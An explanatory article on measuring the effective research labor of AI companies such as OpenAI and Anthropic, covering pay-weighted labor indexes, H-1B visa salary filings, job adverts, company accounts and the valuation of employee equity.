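# Compensation data as a measure of AI researcher quality and effective research labor

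## What does it mean to adjust a count of AI researchers for quality, and why use pay?

Effective research labor is the amount of research work a group of people can supply, measured in units of equal productivity. A researcher who gets twice as much done as a colleague counts as two people, whereas a headcount counts each of them as one. Economists who study progress in artificial intelligence (AI) want to know the effective labor of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders cannot observe how productive these companies' employees are, but they can sometimes observe their pay. Labor statisticians have long used pay as a stand-in for productivity, based on a theory of how employers set wages.

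### Why studies of AI progress need a measure of labor

AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power ("compute") and because researchers find better algorithms, which let a company reach the same capability with less compute. Finding those algorithms takes both people and compute for experiments. To estimate how much each of these contributed to progress, or to predict what happens when one of them stops growing, we have to know how fast each one grew.

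*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the "return to research" as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. Its growth rate is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of research spending. The return to research helps determine whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no further growth in people or chips. In the paper's rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return of about 1. The labor part of the research effort estimate comes from company headcounts.

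An error in the labor figure directly changes the ratio. Suppose researchers account for a third of research spending and compute for the rest. The one-third share is in line with an earlier estimate of model training costs that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If effective labor only doubled each year while headcount tripled, research effort grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year, and the return is about 1.14 instead of 1. The change is modest, but it would be larger in a study that gave labor more weight.

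Even the raw counts are approximate. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds staff numbers for OpenAI and Anthropic only sporadically in company disclosures and press reports, and fills the most recent gap by assuming that growth continued at the previous six months' average rate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, took headcounts for four AI companies from the data provider PitchBook, which does not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff. They assumed that the mix of staff stayed constant, and they list "non-quality differentiated labor" among their simplifications. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish staff numbers split by seniority, and by researchers versus engineers. That would help a good deal, but a new graduate and the leader of a flagship project would still count equally in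 a tally of research scientists alone.

### From pay to productivity

The standard economic answer starts from the marginal product, the extra output (or its money value) that an employer gains from one more worker. Suppose a researcher would add $3 million a year to the value of any of several companies' output, and one of them pays her $1 million a year. A rival can offer $1.5 million and still profit from hiring her. A third company can offer $2 million, and companies can keep gaining by outbidding each other until her pay reaches $3 million. Above that level, an employer loses money by keeping her. If every worker's pay settles at their marginal product in this way, relative pay measures relative productivity, so a person who earns twice as much as a colleague also adds twice as much value.

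Cunningham and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the employer's side. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will shift its budget among inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of extra research. At that point, the ratio of any two inputs' prices equals the ratio of their marginal products. They add that if a company does not optimize perfectly, its spending still reflects its own belief about marginal products. Pay is then evidence of what an employer expected from a person, which may differ from what the person delivered.

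The next step is to combine many workers into one number. Zoghi (2010), in *Measuring Labor Composition*, sets out the usual formula, a pay-weighted labor index:

Δln L = Σⱼ ½ [sⱼ(t) + sⱼ(t−1)] × Δln hⱼ

Here L is labor input, j indexes groups of workers, hⱼ is the hours that group j works (or its headcount, where hours aren't recorded), and sⱼ is the group's share of total pay. Δln is the change in the natural logarithm from one year to the next, which is close to the percentage change when the change is small. The formula multiplies each group's growth by its average pay share over the two years and adds up the results. Economists call this a Törnqvist index. Its growth minus the growth of total hours is the change in "labor composition", the part of labor input growth that comes from a shift toward more or less productive kinds of worker.

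Unlike a payroll total, the index does not change if pay doubles while every group's numbers stay the same, because all the Δln hⱼ terms are zero. A rise in pay changes only the weight given to later hiring.

### How official statisticians do it

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this index in its productivity measures. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of the Bureau's handbook of methods, states the assumptions. Markets are perfectly competitive, so employers pay inputs the value of their marginal products, and production has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. Within each detailed industry, the Bureau sorts workers into 192 groups using four characteristics: eight age bands, six levels of education, two sexes, and whether workers are wage earners or self-employed. It merges groups with few observations. For example, it combines college graduates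 aged 16 and 17 with graduates aged 19 to 24.

The adjustment can matter a lot. The bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in US private nonfarm business in 2025, hours worked grew by 0.4 percent and labor composition by 0.6 percent, so more than half of the 1.1 percent growth in labor input came from composition (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). In 2020 composition jumped by 2.8 percent because businesses shed less skilled workers, which raised the average skill of those who remained. The bureau's *Experimental Labor Composition for Detailed Industries* (2023) shows the adjustment reversing the sign of growth in semiconductor manufacturing, an industry with highly trained staff. Plain hours there fell by 1.4 percent in 2021, but quality-adjusted labor input rose by 0.9 percent because experienced workers' hours recovered after the previous year's cuts.

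The bureau weights workers by group rather than individually, partly because its survey data are too sparse. Zoghi notes that the ideal, in principle, is to treat every worker as a unique input, but even under the categories the bureau used when Zoghi wrote, more than a quarter of the cells held fewer than five people. One person's salary also reflects luck, timing and bargaining as well as skill, and averaging over a group reduces the influence of these other factors. At that time the bureau went further and replaced actual wages with wages it predicted from schooling and experience, so that the weights would reflect only differences plausibly linked to productivity. It now uses the median wage of each group, smoothed over three years.

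An index that put each person in their own group would also fail mathematically. Someone who joins this year worked zero hours last year, and zero has no logarithm, so their growth rate is undefined. In a company that doubles or triples in size every year, this would be true of most of the staff.

However, the choice of groups affects the result. Zoghi recalculated US labor composition growth for 1984 to 2004 in several ways. Switching between predicted and actual wages changed the total by a percentage point or less, but changing the groups had a larger effect. Composition grew by 11.4 percent when workers were grouped by age and education alone, and by only 6.6 percent when detailed industry was added, because employment had moved toward lower-paying industries. The lower figure is better if high-paying industries employ more productive people rather than simply paying similar people more,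 which Zoghi describes as the subject of a long and unsettled dispute.

For AI companies, natural groups would be job levels, such as junior engineers, senior engineers, research scientists and research leads. A group's median pay barely changes when two or three of its members sign very large contracts, so an index built with the bureau's method would mostly ignore the packages that make people think of pay as a measure of AI talent. Using those packages means departing from official practice and treating individuals, or tiny groups, as separate inputs, which removes the averaging that protects the official index.

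### What a payroll total can and cannot reveal

Often the only figure available is a company's total spending on staff. It obeys a simple identity:

payroll = heads × quality per head × price per unit of quality

Dividing payroll by headcount gives average pay, which is the product of quality and price. If a company's average pay doubles, it may have hired people twice as good, paid twice as much for the same people, or done some of both. Separating quality from price requires outside information on what a worker of fixed ability would have cost in each year.

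In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divide research spending by the average income of men with a college degree and call the result the effective number of researchers. This measure adjusts for talent automatically. If a firm expands by hiring weaker researchers at lower pay, spending rises by less than headcount, so the measure does too. But they warn that the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. Average graduate pay would then rise more slowly than the price of a fixed amount of ability, and dividing by it would overstate the effective number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues got similar results using GDP per person as the divisor, partly because the trends they study are so large.

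This problem is harder for AI companies. A general graduate wage is a poor measure of the price of hiring people who can train frontier models, and if that price has risen sharply, dividing pay by the general wage counts the whole increase as higher quality. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no existing price index fits AI research spending, because compute prices fall quickly while wages do not, and they ask companies to build and publish their own.

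An invented company shows how much an estimate of effective labor can depend on how pay is split between quality and price. The company employs 100 engineers at $0.5 million a year each and 10 stars at $10 million each, for a headcount of 110 and a payroll of $150 million. If pay tracks productivity, each star is worth 20 engineers, and the company has 100 + 200 = 300 engineer-equivalents. If the stars are only twice as productive as the engineers, and the rest of their pay has some other cause, the right figure is 100 + 20 = 120. The payroll fits both accounts equally well. Average quality is 2.73 engineer-equivalents per head at $0.5 million each under the first account, and 1.09 at an average price of $1.25 million under the second. If the second is correct, headcount is 8 percent too low and the pay-weighted figure is 150 percent too high, so correcting for quality can produce a much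 larger error than ignoring it. If the stars really were worth 20 engineers each, headcount would miss nearly two-thirds of the company's effective labor.

### Comparing people and tracking growth

The figures of 300 and 120 compare people at a single date. Studies of AI progress mostly need the growth of labor from year to year, which is less sensitive to the value assigned to a star. If the company doubles both its engineers and its stars, effective labor doubles whatever that value is. Whitfill and Wu use the same logic to argue that counting operations staff does no harm as long as their proportion stays constant.

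The trouble starts when the mix changes. Suppose the company hires another 100 engineers, no more stars, and leaves pay alone.

| Measure | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 110 | 210 | 91% |
| Engineer-equivalents if a star is worth 20 engineers | 300 | 400 | 33% |
| Engineer-equivalents if a star is worth 2 engineers | 120 | 220 | 83% |

The pay-weighted index agrees with the middle row. Engineers' share of pay rises from a third before the hiring to a half after it, which averages 5/12. Multiplying that by the natural logarithm of 2 gives log growth of 0.29, or about 33 percent. So the weight on a small, highly paid group also affects measured growth whenever that group expands at a different pace from everyone else.

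The correction is smaller when pay differs less. Labor composition in the US economy as a whole shifts by about half a percent a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2025. If headcount triples and average quality falls by a tenth, effective labor still grows by a factor of 2.7. Ordinary dilution by junior hires would therefore change a growth estimate very little, and only very large productivity differences, of the kind that star researchers' pay suggests, could overturn it.

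Comparing people at one date also requires stronger assumptions. Writing "300 engineer-equivalents" implies that 200 more engineers could replace the ten stars, but equal pay implies at most that one more star would add the same value as 20 more engineers, given the present mix of staff. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects for this reason to growth models that measure research in interchangeable units. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The pay-weighted index is less exposed to the objection because its formula allows groups to be imperfect substitutes. However, it still yields a single total for labor, which cannot show whether a company lacks the one person who could solve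 a particular problem.

Either use of pay data depends on conditions that AI companies may or may not meet:

- Do employers compete hard enough to bid each researcher's pay up to the marginal product, and do all of them pay about the same price for the same ability? Zoghi lists several reasons why wage gaps and productivity gaps can come apart even in ordinary jobs.
- Do the available records cover all of a person's pay? A record of base salary alone would miss bonuses and company shares.
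- Does this year's pay buy this year's work? A company may also be paying for past service, for future discoveries, or to keep someone away from a rival.
- Is the output that the company pays for the same output that the study wants to measure? A researcher can be worth a great deal to one company's revenue and add little to the progress of AI as a whole.

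## What do visa filings, salary sites and job adverts record?

AI companies rarely publish what they pay, but US law makes them disclose some salaries in the forms they file to employ foreign workers and in their job adverts. Salary websites add figures that employees report themselves. The visa forms give the most detail, because the government publishes them with the employer's name, a job title and a wage.

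### What employers enter on a visa form

A company must file a labor condition application (LCA) with the Department of Labor before it can seek an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled foreign workers. Employers use the same form for two smaller programs, the H-1B1 visa for citizens of Chile and Singapore and the E-3 visa for Australians. The table lists the form's entries that are relevant to pay. Its example comes from H1B Salary Data's *Research Engineer at Anthropic, PBC $138,445*, a web copy of a record Anthropic filed in September 2025.

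| Entry | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | The employer's own name for the job | Research Engineer |
| Occupation code | The closest match in the government's list of occupations | Software quality assurance analysts and testers |
| Wage offered | A salary or a range | $138,445–$500,000 |
| Prevailing wage | The official minimum for that occupation, area and wage level | $138,445 |
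| Wage level | One of four grades, from I (entry level) to IV | III |

The Department of Labor's *Labor Condition Application for Nonimmigrant Workers* requires employers to state the lower end of the wage range but not the upper end. The employer promises to pay at least the prevailing wage or its own actual wage for the job, whichever is higher.

The wage levels come from a survey of local pay. Level I is currently the 17th percentile for the occupation and Level IV the 67th, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on DOL proposed rule to update the prevailing wage methodology*. A third of workers in an occupation earn more than its top level, so the levels cannot separate one highly paid researcher from another. Companies also seem to use the levels differently. America by Numbers, a statistics website, lists 49 of 50 Anthropic filings at Level III (*H1B Visa Salaries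 at Anthropic, PBC*) and about half of 63 OpenAI filings at Level II (*H1B Visa Salaries at OpenAI OpCo, LLC*). The two companies compete for similar people, so the difference probably has more to do with how each fills in the form than with whom it hires.

The Labor Condition Application (LCA) has no entry for a bonus, company shares or the worker's name. Companies do not need to file one for US citizens, permanent residents or foreign researchers with an O-1, the visa for people of extraordinary ability, which leading scientists are the most likely to qualify for. A company files the LCA before it petitions for the visa. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) points out that some certified applications never lead to an approved petition, so a record does not prove that anyone started work.

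### Why filings are not people

A single labor condition application (LCA) can cover several positions, and the same worker may need more than one. The employer must give one of six reasons for each position. Only one is new employment; the others are continuing a job, changing its terms, adding a second job, moving from another employer and amending an earlier petition. MyVisaJobs' *2026 Hiring Signals by Occupation* notes that a worker who changes location may need a new LCA even within the same company, because the prevailing wage depends on the area.

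Certified positions can far exceed hires. The Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026) counts 409,668 certified applications from October 2025 to June 2026, covering 830,710 positions. The H-1B lottery admits 85,000 workers a year. The chipmaker Qualcomm alone received certification for 71,203 positions, equal to 84 percent of the lottery's annual places.

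Anthropic's records show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Anthropic, PBC — Visa Sponsorship*, from the immigration services company Ellis, counts 156 applications in 2025. The locations in Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* (2026) add up to 633 positions, including 62 for recruiters, 62 in data science and 62 in finance and strategy.

Many of these positions were probably never meant for particular people. H1B Salary Data's *Research Engineer at Anthropic, PBC $215,000* shows that Anthropic filed for a research engineer under the Australian visa on December 9, 2025, at $215,000 to $500,000. H1B Salary Data also lists a filing from the same day under the Chilean visa, with the same title, range and start date. Its *Finance & Strategy at Anthropic, PBC $153,000* belongs to a similar pair, with a range of $153,000 to $500,000. Anthropic was most likely preparing approvals for whoever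 it hired next. The finance and research engineer positions have the same upper limit of $500,000, which suggests that the top of a range carries little information about pay.

### Current figures, and why they disagree

The next table gives base salaries by role, from Ellis's page on Anthropic and Ellis's *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries* (2026). The OpenAI rows are for 2026 and the Anthropic rows are for 2025.

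| Company and role | Positions | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research scientist | 188 | $178,006 | $360,000 | $685,000 |
| OpenAI, research engineer | 84 | $210,000 | $335,000 | $530,000 |
| OpenAI, software engineer | 411 | $170,000 | $255,000 | $490,000 |
| OpenAI, technical staff, role not stated | 174 | $200,000 | $310,000 | $650,000 |
| OpenAI, finance staff | 42 | $170,000 | $250,000 | $380,000 |
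| Anthropic, technical staff, role not stated | 223 | $155,605 | $315,000 | $600,000 |
| Anthropic, research engineer | 63 | $125,528 | $215,000 | $690,000 |
| Anthropic, finance and strategy | 62 | $117,499 | $152,535 | $230,000 |

Ellis puts Anthropic's overall median at $280,000, while America by Numbers gives $165,000 for 2026, a year when the company was competing hard for staff. The second figure is 41 percent lower, but that gap could arise without anyone's pay having fallen.

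The mix of jobs partly explains the low figures. Of the 50 Anthropic filings that America by Numbers counts, 23 are for sales engineers, human resources specialists, financial analysts, project managers and operations analysts. But the figures for technical jobs are low too, apparently because the site uses the bottom of each pay range. Its averages of $215,000 for research scientists and $153,000 for financial analysts are exactly the minimums on the December forms. It counts three filings for each of these occupations, which would fit one standing application for each of Australia, Chile and Singapore.

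The bottom of the range is often at or just above the legal minimum, which is the prevailing wage. Anthropic's finance range starts at $153,000, and the prevailing wage is $152,069. For research operations the figures are $125,000 and $124,509, according to H1B Salary Data's *Research Operations at Anthropic, PBC $125,000*, and in the September research engineer record they are identical. So although the $165,000 median is not itself a prevailing wage, for many of the jobs behind it the company appears to have rounded the prevailing wage up and listed the result as the lowest salary it might pay.

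The same problem affects Ellis's figures. The median for Anthropic research engineers is $215,000, a third below the median for all technical staff, although the highest salary on the page belongs to a research engineer. Bulk filings that start at $215,000 would produce this median whatever research engineers earn.

Websites also handle ranges differently. MyVisaJobs uses the midpoint, and Salaries USA displays the prevailing wage. Applied to the December research engineer form, these conventions give very different salaries for one job:

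| Convention | "Salary" |
|---|---|
| Prevailing wage | $171,621 |
| Bottom of the range | $215,000 |
| Midpoint of the range | $357,500 |

A careful study would start from the department's own disclosure files. They include every final decision from October 2025 to June 2026, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *OFLC Releases Public Disclosure Data and Selected Program Statistics*. An analyst using them can keep both ends of each range and exclude the bulk applications. The role medians above are approximate because they come from websites that have already made those choices, usually without explaining them.

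### A small and unusual sample

Business Today, summarizing a Business Insider analysis, reports 63 certified applications for OpenAI and 59 for Anthropic in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 (January to March), up from 20 and 10 a year earlier. OpenAI has about 4,000 employees, according to *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026), so the quarter's filings equal less than 2 percent of its staff.

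Dividing so few filings by occupation leaves very few in each group. America by Numbers finds three OpenAI filings under the code for computer and information research scientists, with an average salary of $333,466, and four for mechanical engineers, with an average of $443,750. One unusual hire can move either average by tens of thousands of dollars, so the gap is weak evidence that OpenAI values mechanical engineers more than AI researchers.

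Foreign workers are a large part of the talent pool. The National Foundation for American Policy reports that international students make up 80 percent of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at US universities. However, people who need an H-1B are not representative of a company's researchers. Many have recently left university, while scientists who have lived in the US for longer are more likely to hold a green card. The Economic Policy Institute also cites an estimate that visa holders change jobs less than half as often as comparable US workers. This lower mobility weakens their position in pay negotiations.

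### How visa policy changes the data

Since September 2025 the US government has changed, or tried to change, the cost of an H-1B, the odds of getting one and the minimum wage attached to it. Each change can move the salary figures even if a given researcher's pay stays the same.

President Trump imposed a one-time $100,000 fee on H-1B visa petitions on September 19, 2025. It applied mainly to new petitions for people living abroad, and exempted renewals and most workers already in the US (Munis, 2026, *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee*). On June 8, 2026, a federal judge in Boston struck it down as a tax that Congress had not authorized, though a court in Washington had upheld it. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an appeals court refused on July 24 to suspend the Boston ruling, so the fee could not be enforced during the appeal. In August,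 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a permanent charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts toward the annual limit. On September 18, the president issued a new proclamation, which Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, describes as renewing the blocked fee. The dispute may reach the Supreme Court.

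A fee of this size deters a small business more than an AI company. Lottery applications fell from 343,981 for fiscal 2026 to 211,600 for fiscal 2027, while filings by OpenAI and Anthropic multiplied. The fee also gives companies a reason to hire people already in the US or to use other visas, some of which don't require an LCA. Growth in a company's filings is therefore a poor guide to growth in its staff.

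The fiscal 2027 H-1B lottery was the first to give better odds to applicants at higher wage levels. The Economic Policy Institute reports that 82 percent of the selected registrations were at wage Level II or above. An economist quoted by Business Today expects companies to become less willing to sponsor new graduates. If that happens, the average salary in the filings will rise because they will include fewer junior people.

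In March 2026 the Department of Labor's *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026) proposed to raise all four prevailing-wage levels. Level I would move from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local pay, Level III from the 50th to the 70th, and Level IV from the 67th to the 88th. The department estimates that more than three-quarters of the positions it certified from fiscal 2020 to 2024 would fall below the new minimums, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The rule had reached the White House budget office for review by November 12, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026).

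This rule would distort Anthropic's figures more than OpenAI's. When a company sets the bottom of its salary range at the prevailing wage, a higher prevailing wage raises the figure that most websites display as the salary. A study comparing filings from before and after the rule could mistake the higher legal minimum for an increase in staff quality.

### Salary sites and job adverts

Levels.fyi, a site popular with software engineers, covers some of what the visa forms leave out. Employees anonymously enter their company, job level, base salary, bonus and equity. Some upload an offer letter or tax form as proof, but other entries are unverified. US citizens can contribute as easily as visa holders, but contributors select themselves, and people with unusual pay packages may be either more eager to report them or more afraid of being recognized. Samples also become small when divided by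 job and level. If 5 percent of a company's 4,000 employees contributed, their 200 entries would average four per group across ten kinds of job and five levels. For private companies, the equity entry also depends on how the employee values shares that are not publicly traded.

Other sites are much less useful. Salary.com's *Anthropic Salary* (2026) lists an average of $123,211 and a typical range of $108,505 to $139,132. Even the bottom of Anthropic's pay range for finance staff is above that average.

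Adverts are a better check. California, New York and Washington require most employers to state a pay range when they advertise a job. Two Anthropic adverts offer $320,000 to $405,000 for software engineers and $405,000 to $485,000 for a job that calls for security engineering experience, both excluding equity. These ranges are narrower than those on the visa forms and apply to whoever gets the job, citizen or not. The first range starts close to Ellis's $315,000 median for Anthropic's technical staff, which suggests that the median is a reasonable guide to an ordinary engineer's base pay there.

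Ranges for senior research jobs are wider. The job site Jobera (2026) lists an Anthropic staff research engineer at $350,000 to $850,000, so two people hired through the same advert could differ in base pay by a factor of 2.4. An advert does not show where in the range the new employee's pay falls, or how many people the company hired. Companies also have little reason to advertise when they want to recruit a particular scientist from a rival.

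### One title for almost everyone

OpenAI and Anthropic call most of their engineers and researchers "member of technical staff". OpenAI often adds a role in brackets, such as "research scientist", but no level. Anthropic usually adds nothing, so salaries for its 223 positions under this title in 2025 range from $155,605 to $600,000 with no indication of seniority. The range widened in 2026. *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires, with base salaries hitting $1.38M* (Drecksler, 2026) reports, from Business Insider's reading of the filings, that two members of Anthropic's technical staff had base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million. Drecksler notes that the job title makes it impossible to tell whether they are top researchers or experienced executives.

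This complicates a pay-weighted labor index, which needs groups of similar workers. Grouping by occupation code does not solve the problem, since Anthropic's filings have classified one research engineer as a software tester and another as a research scientist.

Companies seem to set base pay in bands, so a salary may help a little to identify a person's band when the title does not. For example, $405,000 is the top of the range in one Anthropic advert, the bottom in the other, and the median in Ellis's data for technical staff with "manager" in their title. But an analyst who uses pay to define the groups has already assumed that higher-paid people are more senior or more skilled, and so cannot use the index to test whether they are.

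### What base salary can and cannot rank

Base salary can rank broad types of job within one company. In OpenAI's 2026 filings, median base salary is higher for research scientists than for research engineers, and lowest for software engineers. The filings cover 683 positions across these three roles, so the order is probably right, although bulk filings could distort it, as they seem to at Anthropic.

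Comparisons between companies are much weaker because they depend on which website is used. Ellis's medians, from adjacent years, are $285,000 for OpenAI and $280,000 for Anthropic, so the two appear to pay about the same. America by Numbers has $280,000 for OpenAI and $165,000 for Anthropic, so Anthropic appears to pay 41 percent less.

Comparing individual researchers is even harder, because base salary is a small part of their pay. Shibu cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees receive an average of $1.5 million a year in stock. If two researchers have base salaries of $360,000 and $685,000, the ratio of their salaries is 1.9. If each also receives $1.5 million a year in stock, the ratio of their total pay is 1.2. If the first instead receives $0.5 million in stock and the second $5 million, the ratio is 6.6.

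The missing equity also changes estimates of growth. Suppose a company has equal numbers of research scientists and software engineers, and doubles only the scientists. Headcount grows by 50 percent. An index weighted by OpenAI's median base salaries, $360,000 for scientists and $255,000 for engineers, grows by just under 60 percent. If scientists' total pay were five times that of engineers, the index would grow by 83 percent. Most of the difference between 50 and 83 percent would come from bonuses and shares, which visa forms don't record.

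## What do company accounts show, and how should equity be valued?

Unlike the visa forms, company accounts include shares as well as salaries and cover every employee. But they usually give one total for the whole company, and much of that total can come from shares whose value was uncertain when the company awarded them.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in a prospectus before listing its shares in November 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports from the updated prospectus that the company spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee a month, a rate of about $1.28 million a year. Total compensation was a tenth of the quarter's $17 billion revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

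Most of the $1.7 billion is shares rather than cash, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com. The visa filings also suggest this, since Ellis's median base salary for Anthropic, $280,000, is 22 percent of $1.28 million.

The monthly figure implies about 5,300 employees, and *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives the same number for the day of the listing. But a fast-growing company averages fewer employees over a quarter than it has at the end. If Anthropic averaged 4,800 over the quarter, the true cost was about $118,000 per employee per month.

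A larger problem is that the average combines researchers with salespeople, recruiters and lawyers. Suppose half the staff are technical. If technical staff cost twice as much as the others, they average $1.7 million a year. If they cost four times as much, they average $2.05 million. The total is consistent with both cases, so it can't provide the weights for a pay-weighted labor index. It is more useful as a check on estimates for separate jobs, which should add up to roughly $1.7 billion a quarter.

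### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so less is public. Zitron (2026) obtained its audited accounts and reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. Of this, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, probably for computing power. The remaining $8.59 billion is an upper limit on spending on research staff, because it also covered data and any computing from other suppliers.

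OpenAI's UK subsidiary is small, but British companies of its kind must publish their staff costs and average number of employees. The table uses figures from Ingham (2026), *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, and the 2024 average per person from BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. The 2024 staff number is the 2024 total divided by that average.

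| OpenAI's UK subsidiary | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff costs | £60.7 million | £258 million | × 4.3 |
| Average number of staff | about 55 | 110 | × 2 |
| Staff cost per person | £1.1 million | £2.3 million | × 2.1 |
| Research and development costs | £48.2 million | £117.8 million | × 2.4 |

Staff costs more than quadrupled, but this does not show that research labor grew as much, because headcount only doubled. The subsidiary also does commercial work, and research and development fell from about 75 percent of its administrative expenses to 45 percent. Most of the growth in those expenses was therefore outside research, at least by the company's own classification. The doubling of cost per person again combines changes in quality and price, and more valuable shares may account for some of it.

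Shares made up £168 million of the 2025 total, and wages and salaries made up £87.3 million. Wages and salaries averaged £794,000 per person, several times the median base salary in OpenAI's US visa filings. They probably include large cash bonuses, so even the cash part of a payroll total is a poor guide to base salary.

Google DeepMind's UK company files similar accounts. In 2016, it spent about $138 million on roughly 400 staff, or $345,000 each. Its employees receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. These shares trade every day, so this part of their pay has a market price. However, since Google merged DeepMind with its US-based Brain team in 2023, the UK accounts have covered only part of the laboratory.

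OpenAI's early tax returns are the best accounts for information about individuals, because a US nonprofit must list the pay of its officers and highest-paid employees by name. In 2016, OpenAI employed 52 people and spent a little over $7 million on pay and benefits. About $1.9 million of that, or roughly a quarter, went to one leading researcher, Ilya Sutskever. These figures are unusually easy to interpret because the nonprofit had no shares to award and paid its staff in cash. The returns became much less informative after OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and moved most of its staff there.

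### How employees receive equity

Companies pay staff in equity in several forms, which respond differently to a change in the share price.

An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, usually the share's estimated value on the day of the award. If the fixed price is $10 and the share rises to $50, the employee can make $40 by using the option. If the share falls to $8, using the option would lose money. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of the share itself, so it would be worth $50 in the first case and $8 in the second. Young companies often award options and switch to RSUs once their shares become expensive.

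OpenAI used to award a third form, the profit participation unit, which gave the holder a claim on future profits instead of a share in the company. OpenAI had no profits to distribute (Zitron reports an operating loss of $8.78 billion in 2024), so in practice a unit's value depended on what investors would pay for it. The company replaced the units with ordinary equity when it restructured in 2025.

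A study that counts employees' shares as pay should leave out shares that carry no economic rights. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for one such class, Class E, which is for all employees except the co-founders and carries only limited voting rights.

Employees normally earn an award in stages, a process called vesting. Under a common schedule, someone who receives 4,000 RSUs earns 1,000 for each of four years of service and loses the rest if they leave early.

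Private companies often also require a stock market listing or an acquisition before they deliver the shares. An employee can therefore complete all four years and still own none of the shares. This condition has a benefit for employees, because they normally owe income tax when they receive shares. Wilson (2026) notes in *AI liquidity* that without it, they may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any to pay the bill.

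### Four values for one award

Suppose Anthropic awarded an engineer $4 million of RSUs in September 2025, when investors valued the company at $183 billion. The shares vest in four equal yearly parts, each worth $1 million at that valuation. When the first part vested in September 2026, the latest valuation was $965 billion. In November Anthropic listed at $83 a share, a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

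| Value of the first year's shares | Company valuation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| At grant, September 2025 | $183 billion | $1 million |
| At vesting, September 2026 | $965 billion | $5.3 million |
| At sale, if sold at the listing price | $1.5 trillion | $8.2 million |
| To an employee who cannot sell freely | no market price | depends on the employee |

The engineer did the same year of work in every row.

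These amounts ignore dilution, which reduces the fraction of the company each existing share represents when the company issues new shares. Wilson reports that Anthropic's latest private funding round added $65 billion to a company worth $900 billion. New investors therefore received 6.7 percent of the resulting $965 billion company, which lowers the engineer's $5.3 million to about $4.9 million. Issuing other new shares would lower it further. An analyst who knows the share price on both dates can compare the prices directly and skip this correction.

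News reports can also give a company's valuation either before or after adding the new money from a funding round. OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 was $730 billion before and $852 billion after. Comparing a "before" figure from an earlier year with an "after" figure from a later one would exaggerate the rise in the shares' value.

Even the sale value of equity can change within a day. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) puts the first day's close at just over $97. The value of the engineer's shares fell from $11 million to $9.6 million that day. The engineer could not turn most of either sum into cash, because staff could sell only 10 percent of their holdings, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026).

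An employee who cannot sell may value shares well below their market price, because so much of their wealth depends on one company. For example, shares with an equal chance of becoming worth $3 million or nothing have an average payoff of $1.5 million, and an investor with many other holdings might offer close to that. If an employee has $1 million in savings and gets the same benefit from each doubling of wealth, holding the shares is as good as having total wealth of √($1 million × $4 million) = $2 million for certain. The shares are therefore worth $1 million to this employee, a third less than their average payoff. The same calculation gives about $1.4 million for an equally good engineer with $10 million in savings.

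### Which records use which value

Companies record a stock award at its grant-date fair value, which is its estimated worth on the day it is granted, and spread this cost over the vesting period. They would record the engineer's shares at $1 million a year for all four years, however much the share price rose. Anthropic's $1.7 billion therefore combines awards made at very different share prices.

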